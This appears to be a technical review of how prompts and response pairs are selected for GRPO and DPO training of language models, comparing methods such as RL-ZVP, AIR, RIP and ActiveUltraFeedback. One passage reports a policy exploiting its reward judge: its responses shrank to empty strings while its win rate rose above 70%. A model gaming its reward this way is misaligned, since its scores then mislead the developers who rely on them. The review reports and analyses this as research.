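DEPO and AR3PO both lose some mixed groups that dynamic sampling would keep. DEPO drops problems that the policy solves 10% of the time, although more than half of those would have produced a mixed group. Its accuracy peaked when it filtered out about 41% of the prompts and fell when it filtered more. AR3PO generates only four responses to most easy problems. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, four responses have a 66% chance of all being correct, compared with 43% for eight, so part of AR3PO's saving on easy problems comes from learning less from them.

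Counting responses also overstates the savings in time. AR3PO generated 4.2 times fewer responses than DAPO, but generation was only 2.5 times as fast. DAPO's developers point out that when a system waits for every response in a batch, the few longest ones determine how long the batch takes. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues add that generation needs little memory and is easy to spread over many machines, whereas updates need a lot of memory and communication, so they generate many responses and train on a chosen subset. Still, dynamic sampling roughly doubled the total training time in Zheng and colleagues' largest run.

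### Problems that the policy always fails

Some all-wrong prompts become solvable as the policy improves. Zheng and colleagues found that about 20% of previously tied prompts later became useful again.

*SRPO* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, therefore treats the two kinds of tie differently. Nearly half of the groups tied during training, typically because the model kept solving the easier problems. At the end of each pass through the data, the developers removed the problems that the model had solved in all 32 attempts and kept those it had failed every time. Their final model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 41.6% on a coding benchmark, compared with 44.3% and 38.7% for a model trained without this step. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the hard problems and how much from removing the easy ones.

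Keeping problems whose responses are all wrong wastes some compute. At a success rate of 1%, a set of 32 responses includes a right answer only 28% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues found that some problems stayed unsolved throughout training.

Other methods are meant to make these problems useful sooner. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature based on a prompt's history, so that the policy produces more varied responses to prompts that have stopped giving a signal. This improved average accuracy on math benchmarks. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to prompts with a low or zero success rate, which helped most when training from scratch.

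### Problems that the policy always solves

Removing mastered problems could let the policy forget how to solve them. None of these experiments tested this directly, but the way GRPO works suggests when it could happen.

While every response to a prompt is correct, training on it helps preserve the skill only if there is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which DAPO and SRPO don't use. The prompt becomes useful once the policy starts to fail. If the success rate drops from 99% to 90%, a group of eight responses has a 57% chance of including a wrong answer, and GRPO then corrects the policy. Dynamic sampling preserves this safeguard because it keeps sampling responses to the prompt, and GRESO preserves some of it by doing so occasionally. A developer who removes the prompt permanently would not notice the decline.

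Zhang and Stratos permanently remove a prompt once more than 80% of its responses are right, which means at least seven out of eight. A problem with a true success rate of 70% has a 26% chance of reaching that level on any one visit, so the rule removes some problems that the policy has not mastered. Their formula for the success share counts the responses that earn the highest reward in the group, even if that reward is low. If all eight responses put a wrong answer in a box, each earns 0.1 and the share is 100%, so the rule, taken literally, would classify the problem as mastered. Zhang and Stratos describe the filter as a way to remove easy problems, so their code may count only right answers.

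The prompts a chat model has mastered may include harmful requests that it reliably refuses. If those requests were discarded and later training on other prompts made the model more willing to comply, the pool would have no prompts left to correct it. A developer could guard against this by returning a small sample of mastered prompts to the pool in each round.

### Learning from tied groups

Le and colleagues argue that tied groups are worth training on. If a program has checked the answers, the developer knows whether a tied group is all right or all wrong, even though GRPO ignores that information. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards all-right groups and penalizes all-wrong ones. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) its own advantage, based on the entropy $H_t$ of the policy's prediction at that point, which is high when the policy was unsure what to write next:

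$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if every response is right} \\ -\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_k - H_t\big) & \text{if every response is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a response has three tokens with entropies of 0, 0.5 and 2, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If every response in the group is correct, the advantages are 0, 0.05 and 0.2, so the policy learns most from the tokens where it was most uncertain. If every response is wrong, the advantages are −0.2, −0.15 and 0. Le and colleagues penalize uncertain tokens less in wrong answers so that the policy can still explore other paths from those points.

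RL-ZVP reached an average accuracy of 55.1% with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.9% for GRPO. Dynamic sampling reached 49.6% with 5.3 times as many responses. With the smaller model, RL-ZVP scored 33.9%, GRPO 31.1% and dynamic sampling 32.9%.

RL-ZVP's lead over GRPO depends on how it is set up. On three benchmarks with the smaller model, RL-ZVP averaged 49.9% with $\alpha$ at 0.1, while GRPO averaged 46.8%. The lead disappeared when Le and colleagues halved $\alpha$, and RL-ZVP did worse than GRPO when they tripled it. Using only the all-right or only the all-wrong groups gave about 47.5% in either case, so both kinds contributed. Giving every token an advantage of plus or minus 1, without entropy, gave 46.9%, almost the same as GRPO. But this change also made most updates much larger, so the comparison doesn't prove that entropy is the right guide.

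Later work supports the general idea more than the particular formula. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models on tied groups alone to compare RL-ZVP with its own method, which sets each token's advantage by a contrast between predictions. Its method did 3.2% better on average. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares RL-ZVP with a method that fine-tunes the policy on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions. With two small Qwen models, RL-ZVP scored slightly higher on text and video tasks and slightly lower on image tasks.

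### Removing easy prompts more strictly

Zhang and Stratos found that a stricter filter can help, depending on the training method. Their method, ReNCE, raises the probability of each right answer relative to the wrong answers in the same group. They compared two filters when training Qwen3-4B. One removed only problems whose responses all scored alike, and the other also removed every problem the policy solved more than half of the time. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

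| Training method | Ties removed | Only problems solved at most half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| DAPO | 61.8 | 61.5 |

The stricter filter raised ReNCE's accuracy by 4.1 points but made no real difference to DAPO. Zhang and Stratos's repeated evaluations vary enough to imply a standard error of about 2 points for ReNCE's average, so the gain is suggestive but not certain. Their explanation is that a group with many right answers and few wrong ones offers little contrast, and ReNCE depends on contrast more directly than DAPO does. When the filter removed only ties, ReNCE improved at first and then became unstable.

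This may matter for DPO, which also learns by contrasting responses. Zhang and Stratos saw similar instability in their DPO runs, which removed only ties and reached 57.8% accuracy. A version of ReNCE with a DPO-style pairwise loss and the stricter filter reached 60.2%. The filter may not explain the difference, because the two runs differed in other ways, including a penalty that kept the policy close to its previous version.

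### From math problems to preference data

Several of these methods depend on knowing which answers are right. SRPO keeps problems whose answers are all wrong and drops those whose answers are all right, AR3PO stops sampling at the first right answer, and RL-ZVP rewards all-right ties and penalizes all-wrong ones. If a reward model gives four responses the same score of 2.0, a developer can't easily tell whether they are all good or all bad, because the absolute level of a score carries little information. Le and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong rewards and leave graded or ambiguous feedback as an open problem. Zhao and colleagues say their method may not work on tasks without checkable answers.

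When people label the preference pairs, labels may cost more than generation, so predicting ties in advance is less valuable than in reinforcement learning, where generation is the main expense. GRESO is also less useful in iterative DPO if each round uses new prompts, because it needs results from earlier visits to the same prompt. A predictor like DEPO's could work on new prompts, but it would have to learn to predict the spread of a reward model's scores instead of a success rate.

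## How much does prompt selection add compared with response-pair selection?

How much prompt selection adds depends on how good the response pairs already are. Choosing better pairs gives large gains over random pairs. In one experiment, it raised the average score on four benchmarks by 8 points more than random pairs did, without dropping any prompts. If a developer already pairs each prompt's best response with its worst, changing the pairs seems to help less, and filtering the prompts can help more.

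### One gap, two selections

When a developer pairs each prompt's best response with its worst, filtering by the gap between their rewards selects both prompts and pairs. Some developers don't try to separate the two effects. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of Japanese language models built their DPO data. They sampled four responses per prompt, had a judge model grade each from 1 to 10, and paired the best with the worst. For general prompts, they kept the pair only if the best grade was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. Grades of 9, 8, 7 and 4 produce a pair of 9 and 4. A prompt with grades of 9, 9, 8 and 8 drops out of training because the gap is too small, and one with grades of 6, 5, 3 and 1 drops out because its best response isn't good enough.

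A rule for selecting response pairs can also remove prompts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) sampled ten responses per prompt, giving 45 possible pairs, and checked the facts in each response with a tool called VeriScore. It required the two responses in a pair to differ enough in factual precision and to be similar in length, so that the model wouldn't just learn to change the length of its answers. Prompts with no qualifying pairs were removed, and 3,700 pairs remained. If the trained model improved, either the choice of pairs or the removal of prompts could be the reason.

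### A two-by-two experiment

A developer can separate the two effects by training four models. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 40 | 43 |
| Selected prompts | 42 | 44 |

Prompt selection adds 2 points with random pairs and 1 point with selected pairs. Pair selection adds 3 points with random prompts and 2 with selected prompts. Together they add 4 points instead of 5 because their effects overlap. A developer who trained only the models with neither selection and with both couldn't tell how much of the 4-point gain came from each.

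All four models need the same number of prompts, and the two models in each row need the same prompts. The second condition is easy to break. If the filter uses the reward gap within the training pair, changing the pairing rule also changes which prompts pass. The developer should therefore measure each prompt's reward spread over all its responses before drawing the pairs.

Even this design compares selection rules rather than reward gaps. If one prompt's scores have twice the standard deviation of another's, its random pairs and its best-worst pairs both have twice the average gap. To hold the gap constant, the developer would also have to restrict the pairs drawn from each prompt.

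Guo and colleagues compared high-spread, random and low-spread prompts, training every model on best-worst pairs. Their comparison therefore belongs in the right-hand column. It shows how much prompt selection adds with best-worst pairs, but not how much it would add with random pairs.

### AIR adds one improvement at a time

*AIR* added improvements to a DPO recipe one after another, training on 14,000 pairs at each step. The scores are averages over five benchmarks on a 100-point scale.

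| Step | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 40.37 | |
| Grade responses one at a time instead of in pairs | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Use pairs with a moderate difference in grades | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Use pairs with high grades | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Mix the policy's own responses with other models' | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Select prompts with low variance | 45.68 | 1.07 |

The three response-pair rules gained 2.46 points in total, and prompt selection then added 1.07. The relative gains varied by benchmark. On WildBench, the pair rules gained 4.8 points and prompt selection 1.2. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 3.0 and 2.1. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades 80 multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, they were nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.19.

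The smallest gains may be noise. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model with DPO under five random seeds, and the models' average score over four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the noise in *AIR* is similar, the difference between two steps has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The 0.45-point gain from moderate grade differences could then easily be chance, but the 1.07-point gain from prompt selection is probably too large for that.

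*AIR* presents the steps as independent contributions, but adding them in sequence can't establish that they are independent. The paper tests three of the four combinations of prompt and pair selection. The scores are 42.15 with neither, 44.61 with selected pairs only and 45.68 with both. The missing model would use low-variance prompts and unrestricted pairs. If it scored 43.22, the two effects would be independent. If it scored 44.15, prompt selection would add 2.00 points by itself and pair selection only 1.53 afterwards, so reversing the order of the steps would make prompt selection look more valuable.

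Prompt selection and response-pair selection probably overlap, because high variance usually comes from a poor response and the pair rules had already removed many pairs that contained one. If applied strictly, the rules require a chosen grade of at least 8 and a difference of at most 3, so the rejected response must have a grade of at least 5. The rules also exclude any prompt for which no response earned at least an 8, so some of the 2.46 points may come from dropping hard or unclear prompts.

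The pair rules looked much more powerful when *AIR* tested them separately. On Arena-Hard, pairs with a moderate grade difference beat pairs with a wide one by 11.8 points, but beat pairs with a difference of 1 by only 0.2 points. Pairs whose chosen response had a high grade beat pairs whose chosen response had a low grade by 17.1 points.

These separate tests compare a good group of pairs with a bad one. The step-by-step sequence compares the good group with the usual mixture, so it is a better guide to what a developer would gain. The test of high grades is also partly a test of prompts, because it did not hold the prompts constant, and a prompt that yields a chosen response graded 9 is probably easier or clearer than one that yields a 5.

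### Changing the rejected response on WildChat

Yu and colleagues compared their prompt filter, RIP, with changing only the response pairs. They kept all 20,000 WildChat prompts and the same chosen responses, but for the rejected response they used the one at the 25th percentile of the 64 responses instead of the lowest-scoring one.

| Training data | Pairs | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
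|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, best and worst responses | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| All prompts, best and 25th-percentile responses | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Filtered prompts, best and worst responses | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

Filtering prompts scored higher than changing the response pairs on every benchmark. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that a bad rejected response or a wide reward gap indicates a poor prompt more than a poor choice of pair. The AlpacaEval results support this interpretation, since filtering raised the score by 9.4 points and changing the pairs did not improve it.

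The other two benchmarks support them less. Changing the rejected response gained 2.8 points on Arena-Hard and 3.0 on WildBench, compared with 5.2 and 4.1 for filtering. On WildBench's coding and debugging tasks, both methods raised the score from 37.1 to 41.4. The Arena-Hard scores have 95% confidence intervals of about 2 points either way, so the difference between 40.7 for changing the rejected response and 43.1 for filtering is uncertain. Filtering also had more chances to do well, because Yu and colleagues tuned cut-offs for three measures but tried only four alternative rules for the rejected response.

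Prompt selection and response-pair selection both start with 1.28 million sampled and scored responses. Prompt selection then removes 77% of the prompts, which makes the DPO step much shorter and would avoid most of the labeling if people compared the final pairs. Changing the rejected response has neither benefit. But a developer who needs 20,000 training prompts after filtering has to start with nearly 90,000, if the same share passes.

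### How bad should the rejected response be?

Xiao and colleagues studied this question in more detail, with the prompts unchanged. They picked responses at seven reward levels: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They then trained four language models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings of these levels.

Rejected responses worked best when they scored about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than at the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five responses is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the worst of 64 is 2.3 below and the worst of 400 is 3.0 below. A developer who always rejects the worst response therefore uses more extreme failures as sampling increases, which fits the decline that Xiao and colleagues saw when they paired the best response with the worst and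 raised the number of samples.

Their practical solution is to use the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. With 400 samples, the average gap between the two is then about 4.1 standard deviations, compared with 5.9 when the worst of all 400 is rejected. More sampling improves the chosen response without making the rejected one more extreme, and performance kept improving as the number of samples grew. The worst of five falls more than two standard deviations below the mean only 11% of the time, so the exact level of the rejected response seems to matter less than avoiding the extreme.

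On a bell curve, the 25th percentile is only 0.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the levels Yu and colleagues tested on WildChat fell on either side of the best one. Xiao and colleagues recommend a level close to the second-worst of 64 responses, which the WildChat experiment did not test. A better choice of rejected response might have recovered more of the filter's gain.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

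*ActiveUltraFeedback* selects a pair of responses for every prompt but does not select the prompts. It gathers responses from 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of reward models estimates a reward for each response, with upper and lower bounds that reflect how much the ensemble's estimates differ. A selection rule picks two responses, a large language model judges which is better, and the ensemble trains on the new label before the next batch of 64 prompts.

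The developers compared several selection rules. Suppose the ensemble gives these estimates for three responses:

| Response | Estimated reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

- **InfoMax** picks the pair with the most uncertain preference. This is A and B, because the probability that people prefer A could be anywhere from 18% to 97%.
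- **Double Thompson sampling (DTS)** draws a random reward for each response from between its bounds and takes the highest, then repeats the draw to find a second response. It also picks A and B, because C can never come out on top.
- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)** takes the highest response from one draw and the lowest from another. It usually picks A and C.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the largest possible lead. This is B over C, because B could score as high as 3.0 and C as low as −1.5, a lead of 4.5.

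DRTS and DeltaUCB, the developers' own rules, both select for wide gaps. The next table shows the average grades (from 1 to 5) of the responses each rule selected, and how much DPO training on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts improved the starting model. Improvement is averaged over AlpacaEval, GSM8K (school math problems), IFEval (precise instructions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

| Rule | Chosen grade | Rejected grade | Average gain | AlpacaEval gain |
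|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 28.9 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 25.9 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 31.6 |

The last rule always pairs a large model's response with a small model's and needs no judge. It did best with DPO but lost much of its advantage with two other training methods. Reward models trained on its pairs were also worse than those trained on random pairs.

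DRTS gained 8.1 points more than random pairs. The headline figure may be slightly high, since the average gain over five random seeds was 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, but the lead over random pairs is still far larger than the variation between seeds. DRTS is not clearly better than pairing the best and worst of all 30 responses, but it requires the judge to grade only two responses per prompt instead of 30.

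Selecting pairs for uncertainty alone did worse than selecting them at random. InfoMax's pairs may have been very informative for the ensemble, but they were of little use for training the policy because the chosen responses were mediocre and the responses in each pair differed little in quality.

DTS selected better chosen responses than DRTS but gained 10 points less, apparently because its rejected responses were almost as good as its chosen ones. This also complicates the conclusion of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that the quality of the chosen response drives the success of DPO and the rejected response matters less. The paper attributes the benefit of wide gaps between the two responses mainly to the better chosen responses that come with them. Its conclusion may still hold among pairs that already have a clear gap.

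Wide gaps did well here, even though *AIR* found that pairs with the widest grade differences did worst. The benchmarks explain part of the disagreement. Pairing the best and worst of 30 responses brought large gains on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, but it did no better than random pairs on GSM8K and lowered the IFEval score by 1.6 points. The mix of models in the pool also matters. Performance fell substantially when the developers restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, but the five largest and five smallest models together did nearly as well as all 30.

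DPO models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The paper's abstract claims comparable or better results than earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data, while its introduction says one-third. A reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full dataset of original pairs. These figures exclude the labels used to train the existing reward model that the ensemble started from, which the developers chose for its strong performance. They also exclude the compute needed to generate 30 responses per prompt.

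Guo and colleagues found that a tenth of the UltraFeedback prompts, selected for high PVar, worked about as well as all of them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* achieved a similar reduction by choosing better response pairs, without selecting prompts. It lists prompt selection as future work, so its experiment can't show whether combining the two methods would reduce the data further.

### The closest match to the full design

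None of these experiments is a clean two-by-two comparison of prompt selection and pair selection. *AIR* has no model trained on selected prompts with ordinary pairs, while Xiao and colleagues and *ActiveUltraFeedback* vary only the pairs. Yu and colleagues come closest in an appendix, where they combine two single filters with two choices of rejected response. They score each trained model by the average ArmoRM reward of its answers to validation prompts.

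| Prompts | Reject the worst response | Reject the 25th-percentile response |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1830 | 0.1842 |
| Filtered for a narrow gap | 0.1854 | 0.1860 |
| Filtered for a high rejected reward | 0.1880 | 0.1868 |

Filtering prompts helped with both kinds of pair. The gap filter raised the reward by 0.0024 when the rejected response was the worst one and by 0.0018 when it was the 25th-percentile one. The rejected-reward filter raised it by 0.0050 and 0.0026. Switching from the worst response to the 25th-percentile one had a smaller and less consistent effect. It raised the reward by 0.0012 without a filter and by 0.0006 with the gap filter, but lowered it by 0.0012 with the rejected-reward filter. These pairing effects could be noise, because similar runs on WildChat differed by up to 0.0014.

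The numbers of prompts differ, which probably makes filtering look weaker than it is, since training on a random half of the prompts scored slightly lower than training on all of them. A more serious problem is that the filters use the reward of the rejected response, so changing that response also changes which prompts pass, and the two models in a filtered row trained on different prompts. Both kinds of pair also include the best of 64 responses, so the table can't show how filtering would work with random pairs.

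The overlap between the two methods still makes sense, because rejecting a less extreme response helps when the worst one is very bad, and the filter on rejected reward removes most prompts where that happens. A developer who uses this filter probably gains little by also rejecting the 25th-percentile response instead of the worst one.

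## Does active selection beat random sampling over repeated rounds?

Active selection does not reliably beat random sampling. In active selection, a developer chooses a batch of prompts or response pairs to label, trains the policy on the labels, and uses the new policy to choose the next batch. The method reduced the number of labels needed in early experiments with small models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later compared it with random sampling in 27 settings with newer models, and random sampling had the higher win rate in 17. Two other methods from 2026 did beat random sampling. Both estimate what the labeller would say instead of relying only on the policy's probabilities.

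### Entropy first, then the gap in implicit reward

The method that Oh and colleagues tested comes from Muldrew and colleagues. On a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, one round of the full version went like this:

1. Draw 8,192 posts at random and estimate the policy's entropy on each from eight sampled summaries.
2. Keep the 2,048 posts with the highest entropy and generate a pair of summaries for each.
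3. Keep the 128 pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.
4. Ask GPT-4 which summary in each pair is better.
5. Reset the policy to its starting point and train it with DPO on all the labels so far.

Muldrew and colleagues also ran each stage alone, on this task and on one in which the policy finishes movie reviews in a positive tone. The policies were small, with about 800 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of wins against the starting model for reviews and against a human-written summary for posts, averaged over nine random seeds.

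| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy only | Gap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews, 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries, 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Selecting by entropy alone was little better than random sampling. Selecting by the gap beat random sampling by 6 points on reviews with 256 labels, matching the result of roughly 450 random labels, but the lead shrank to 2 points with 768 labels. Adding entropy to the gap helped on larger batches of reviews but not consistently on summaries, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap alone.

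The gap could not have helped with the first 128 labels, because every implicit reward is zero before training. The rule starts to work only after training on some labels has changed the policy.

### Why entropy is not reward spread

For $N$ sampled responses, the entropy estimate is

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_n \mid x)$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the wording is, whereas reward spread measures how much the responses differ in score. Suppose a policy answers a yes-or-no question correctly half of the time. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is then at its maximum, but the entropy is only 0.69 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A 300-token speech with half a nat of entropy per token has a total entropy of 150 nats, even if every version is equally good.

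The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so ranking by entropy also favors prompts that call for long answers. The weak results for entropy are therefore little evidence of how well reward variance or PVar would have done in the same loop.

### Small gaps instead of large ones

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion about implicit gaps. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, and sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. They used the reward model PairRM instead of human labellers. In one set of runs they chose among the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, and in another they chose which prompts to keep. Both times, selecting for the smallest gaps produced the best models, random selection came second, and selecting for the largest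 gaps came last.

They then ran three rounds, each with 10,000 new prompts. For every prompt they took the pair with the smallest gap, then labelled the half of those pairs with the smallest gaps. The policy improved in every round, whereas with random selection it improved at first but had declined by the end.

Yang and colleagues also advise spending more of the labelling budget in early rounds, because a better early policy writes better responses for later rounds to learn from. They divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds in different ways:

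| Prompts per round | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, PairRM as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 13.49 | 19.41 |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 13.11 | 19.57 |
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 12.05 | 19.06 |

The evidence for this advice is weak. The two judges disagree about the best schedule, and on 805 test prompts the standard error of one win rate can exceed one percentage point. Spending the budget early also suits some selection rules better than others. Under Muldrew and colleagues' rule, it would waste much of the budget unless the policy had already learned from some preference data, because the rule would otherwise have nothing to rank by in the first round.

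The two papers disagree partly because their policies were at different stages of training. Yang and colleagues note that the earlier experiments began without any preference training and used very few labels, and suggest that large gaps produce larger updates in that setting. DPO's gradient gives a pair with a wide gap a high weight when the label contradicts the policy and a low weight when it agrees. The average weight of these pairs is therefore higher than that of tied pairs only if the policy is wrong more than half of the time. The DPO-trained Llama ordered 61% to 63% of its largest-gap pairs correctly, so those pairs gave it smaller updates on average than tied pairs would have.

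Muldrew and colleagues credit their gains to pairs that the policy ranked confidently but wrongly, which turned up more often under their selection rule than under random sampling. Labeling these pairs is valuable because it corrects errors that earlier labels left in place. But the gap in implicit reward is wide whether the policy is confidently right or confidently wrong, so the developer has to pay for the label to find out which.

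### A proof that random prompts can fail

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts at random can leave a policy with an error that doesn't shrink. Its example has $N$ prompts with two responses each, and a reward that is a weighted sum of two features. In $N-1$ prompts, the responses differ only in the first feature. In the last prompt, the better response scores higher on the second feature and lower on the first.

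A developer who labels a few random prompts will probably miss the last one. Without it, the labels carry no information about the second feature, so the reward model gives that feature no weight and picks the wrong response to the last prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time.

Their algorithm, APO, avoids this by labelling the prompt and pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain given the labels so far. After $T$ labels, its error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the labels halves the bound.

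The theorem measures error on the single worst prompt. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the loss on that prompt is about 9.2 points of reward, but the average loss over all prompts is less than 0.001, so a benchmark that averages over prompts would not detect the large loss. The result matters more when a rare prompt is important, such as an unusual request for dangerous help.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticizes this focus on the worst case and on uncertainty alone. Its simpler method labels the pair with the highest value of

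$$\text{uncertainty} - |\text{estimated reward difference}|$$

where the uncertainty is half the width of a confidence interval. If one pair has an estimated difference of 3 ± 2 and another has 0.2 ± 1, APO would choose the first. But the first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the better response is already clear. The second runs from −0.8 to 1.2, and a label could still settle which response wins. The new rule gives them −1 and 0.8, and chooses the second.

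Das and colleagues also tested APO on language models, and the resulting policies beat those from random sampling 60% to 40% in two experiments. In the first, GPT-2 wrote movie reviews, and a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The second used Gemma-2B and dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Das and colleagues built its training pool so that 56% of the pairs were near-ties and only 12.5% had a wide reward gap, and they note that random sampling is likely to do badly in such a pool. The gain could be smaller on an ordinary pool. In both experiments, APO selected from existing pairs, so the results don't show what happens when the policy writes new responses in every round.

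### Twenty-seven comparisons with random sampling

Oh and colleagues generated new responses from the current policy throughout training. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness prompts, helpfulness prompts, and UltraFeedback. Active selection ranked prompts by entropy and then kept the pairs with the largest implicit gaps. Random sampling used the same number of labels and training steps. They averaged each result over three seeds.

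The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small reward model that a policy can easily exploit, to three versions of GPT-5. The table shows how often random sampling led and its average lead, measured in win rate against the starting model.

| Judge | Comparisons | Random sampling ahead | Average lead of random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork (8B) | 9 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Beaver (7B, trained for safety) | 3 | 0 | −7.5 |
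| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 6 | 6 | 7.6 |

Active selection did worse than random sampling in every test that used a GPT-5 judge. With the standard GPT-5 as judge on UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting point in 54.7% of comparisons after random sampling and 49.0% after active selection.

Win rates are unreliable here because the same judge labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

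Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six settings with random sampling and in three with active selection. Results varied widely between seeds. For Gemma-2B with Beaver on harmlessness prompts, average accuracy fell by 9.6 points under random sampling and rose by 0.1 under active selection. The standard deviation under random sampling was 15.9 points, which would fit one run losing about 28 points while the other two barely changed. With DeBERTa as the judge, Gemma-2B lost 12.4 points under random sampling and 0.4 under active selection.

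These collapses explain most of active selection's successes. It led by more than 2 points in six settings, and random sampling had collapsed in all six. So the best argument for active selection is that it can make a fragile training run more stable, but it doesn't do this reliably. On UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B with Skywork as the judge collapsed under both methods, and Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa collapsed only under active selection.

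Each cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random sampling. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection gains so little because modern models already have strong abilities from pretraining and can learn enough from any sample of their own responses.

The experiments tested only one selection rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. The rule combined entropy with large implicit gaps, which Yang and colleagues had already found worse than random selection. The results are strong evidence against this rule, but they don't cover reward variance, PVar or any other measure based on an external reward model.

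### Two methods that did better

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report much larger savings in labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model by reinforcement learning, updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses and labelled the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most about the winner. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained offline on 200,000.

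Part of this tenfold reduction comes from learning online, because the offline method draws all its pairs from the starting policy. A fairer comparison is with an online version that labels two random responses out of the 16, and Asghari and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement beat this too. However, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices, and the method selected a pair of responses for every prompt rather than selecting which prompts to use.

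In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by contrast, pairs chosen for uncertainty trained worse policies than random pairs. The results probably differ because the two systems use the labels differently. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the policy trained with DPO directly on the uncertain pairs. Asghari and colleagues used the labels to improve a reward model, and their policy then learned mostly from other pairs, in which the reward model scored one response high and the other low.

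Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, found a way to use DPO directly. Their method trains a separate estimator to predict the labeller's choice. If $q$ is the estimated probability that the labeller prefers the first response and $p$ is the policy's own prediction, a pair's priority is

$$|q - p| \times \text{novelty}$$

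The novelty term is high when the pair would push the policy in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. The first term is the expected size of the correction, so the rule does not favor wide or narrow implicit gaps in themselves. If the policy predicts 90%, the first term is zero when the estimator also gives 90%, however wide the implicit gap is, and 0.6 when the estimator gives 30%. If the policy predicts 50%, the term is 0.4 when the estimator gives 90% and zero when the estimator also gives 50%.

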